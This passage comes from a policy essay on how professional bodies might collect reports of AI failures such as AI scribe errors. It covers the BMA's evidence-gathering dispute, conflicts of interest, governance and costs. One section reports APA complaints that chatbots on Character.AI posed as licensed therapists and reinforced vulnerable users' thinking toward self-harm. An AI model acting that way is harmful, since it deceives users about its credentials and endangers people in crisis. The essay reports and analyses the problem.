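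Nurses' organisations had objected earlier to the wider campaign. Clinical Services Journal's *NMC clarifies role of Advanced Practitioners as BMA calls for views* reported that when the BMA first asked for reports, the NMC replied that advanced practitioners were not substitutes for doctors. The Royal College of Nursing, the nurses' union, responded to the BMA's survey in *Advanced nursing practice 'integral part' of NHS workforce* (2026), citing "robust evidence" that these nurses enhance patient safety. The plainest complaint about who was collecting the evidence concerned the rota figures rather than the portal. Nursing Standard's *Is advanced nursing practice under attack, and why?* pointed out that newspaper stories about nurses covering doctors' shifts relied on data from "the doctors’ trade union".

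The BMA gave its critics some support when it promised, in an earlier version of its web page, to use the information to challenge any steps that "diminish the role of doctors". Doctors therefore knew before writing their reports which argument the BMA would use them to support. The form also asked only about problems, so it could not show whether advanced practitioners made more mistakes than doctors in the same jobs. A particular report could still be accurate, and doctors on the ward may be the only people who saw what happened.

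One advantage of a portal for AI failures over the BMA's is that outsiders could check reports that name no one. A report about an AI scribe can leave out every person and still give the product, the version and the words the scribe got wrong, so someone with no stake in the dispute can repeat the test. When a report about a colleague names neither the colleague nor the patient, an outsider has almost nothing to check.

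### The American Psychological Association and chatbot therapists

Psychologists also have a professional interest in the software they complained about, since a chatbot that acts as a therapist competes with them. The American Psychological Association (APA) wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in December 2024, asking it to investigate whether Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and other chatbot companies were engaging in deceptive practices, according to Harrison Dupré in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*.

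In February 2025 the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, appeared before an FTC panel to warn about chatbots "masquerading" as therapists. The Star's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story, says that he cited court cases about two teenagers who had consulted "psychologists" on Character.AI. He said such chatbots reinforced a user's thinking where a therapist would challenge it, and could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others.

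The APA's evidence came from lawsuits, not from psychologists' reports. This made the association's own interest less important, because anyone could read the court papers. But it was relying on allegations that no court had yet decided, and two cases could not show how common the problem was. Psychologists may see little of the problem themselves, since some people talk to a chatbot instead of a therapist.

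In June 2025 a coalition of consumer and other groups sent a complaint to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state, with a copy to the APA. The complaint, Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), treats the chatbots as unlicensed practitioners, which is one of the few arguments that could give a professional regulator a claim over software. In September the FTC ordered seven companies to hand over information about companion chatbots. The APA testified to a Senate subcommittee that same month (Prinstein, 2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*) and presented to FDA advisers in November (Wright, 2025, *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*).

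The FTC also faced pressure from parents' lawsuits and press coverage, so the APA cannot take sole credit for the inquiry. Still, an association with no power over developers got a hearing from three parts of the federal government within a year. It helped that the complaint fell within the FTC's remit, because a chatbot that calls itself a psychologist makes a false claim to consumers. A college complaining about an AI scribe that confuses two drug names would need a different agency, because the scribe makes no such claim.

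### Conflicts of interest over AI

Doctors may fear that AI will replace them. The BMA's *New survey shows patients want more investment in doctors prioritised* (June 2026), a press release about threats to the number of doctors, mentions plans for more AI in healthcare alongside plans for more advanced practitioners. If the BMA opened a portal for AI failures, suppliers could respond to every finding by citing that press release. Members might also report the software's mistakes more readily than its successes. That would hardly affect the search for faults, but it would seriously weaken any claim that the software was worse than a doctor.

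A professional association may also be tempted to blame the tool, because it exists partly to defend its members. A doctor who mumbled a drug's name, or a lawyer who never opened the cases she cited, would look better if the software were at fault.

Other bodies have a reason to play failures down. Many American bar associations offer members free or discounted access to commercial legal research services, some of which now include AI. A college might endorse a scribe, run paid courses on it or accept its supplier's sponsorship for a conference. Such a body could be slow to publish bad news about a product it promotes or earns money from. Government hosts have a similar conflict. NHS England keeps the register of scribe suppliers, so a run of failures at one of them would reflect badly on its own checks.

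The best reply is to separate the people who judge reports from those who campaign or sell. A panel could include practising professionals, a software engineer and a patient, none of them employed by the host or paid by a supplier. CROSS already leaves comments on reports to an expert panel. The host's press office should not see findings before publication.

The host should also announce its criteria for publishing reports before the first one arrives. It might promise to publish whenever three unconnected practices report the same error and a test reproduces it, and to include cases in which the user turned out to be at fault. Readers would then have less reason to suspect the host of picking the reports that suited it, though the rule would not correct for members choosing what to send in.

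Joint ownership can help where the owners want different things. Two institutions own CROSS, although both represent engineers. A scheme for AI scribes could belong to bodies for doctors, nurses, pharmacists and patients. The quarrel over advanced practitioners suggests that doctors' and nurses' organisations would read each other's drafts closely. They would also argue more, so the panel needs authority to issue an urgent warning without waiting for every owner to agree. The engineer on the panel matters because the owners might share a bias against suppliers, since they all represent people who use the software or depend on it.

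The body that receives reports need not investigate the most serious cases itself. In a paper for CSET, Dixon and Frase recommend a separate, independent agency to find the root cause of significant AI incidents, as investigation boards do in transport. A professional body that passed these cases to such an agency would have less chance to influence the findings.

### What a scheme would cost

NASA's budget is the most useful comparison, at about $24 a report. A small scheme would cost far more per report. At NASA's rate, a college with 1,000 reports a year would spend $24,000, which would not pay for one full-time member of staff in most offices.

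Suppose each of those 1,000 reports takes a staff member two hours to read, query, de-identify and record, and half also need an hour of a doctor's time. That comes to 2,500 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time posts. The college would also need legal advice, secure storage, and somebody to test the software, write to suppliers and publish the results. If the scheme cost £200,000 a year and the college had 50,000 members, each member would pay £4 a year. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a large college could afford a modest scheme and that a small specialist society would need partners.

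The scheme would cost more to run if it succeeded. With 10,000 reports, reading and recording alone would occupy more than 12 people. The college could ask volunteers to do the expert review, or examine only a sample of the common errors in detail. It could also choose not to reply to reports, as the BMA does, which would save a good deal of work but remove one reason for people to report again.

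Members' fees keep a scheme independent of suppliers, but a cut in the college's budget could end it. Government money is steadier as long as ministers support the work. Developers would receive free testing, so they could reasonably pay too, provided the levy was fixed and they had no say over what the scheme published. A voluntary donation from one supplier would be worse than no money, because its competitors would never trust the results.

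### Professionals who belong to no association

Membership is often optional, so a scheme that accepted reports only from members would miss some doctors, lawyers and engineers. Non-members may also work differently, for instance in temporary posts or very small firms, and so run into different failures.

Many people who use the software belong to a different profession from the body's members. An advanced nurse practitioner may use the same AI scribe as the GP she works alongside, but she would be unlikely to report its errors to the BMA, which is campaigning to take people in her role off doctors' rotas. A professional body's disputes can therefore leave gaps in its data, even when they have nothing to do with software.

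The simplest approach is to decide who can report by the work they were doing rather than the body they belong to. A medical scheme could accept anyone who used an AI system in patient care, check their registration number or work email address, and then delete that detail. Counsellors and others whose occupations the law does not regulate can join voluntary registers that the Professional Standards Authority accredits, and the organisations that run those registers could tell them about the scheme.

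Members might object to paying for reports from people who contribute nothing. But a doctor who uses an AI scribe gains as much from a nurse's report about that scribe as from another doctor's. Patients and people who represent themselves in court would need another way to report, such as a public AI incident database, because a professional body's experts could rarely ask them the questions that make a report useful.
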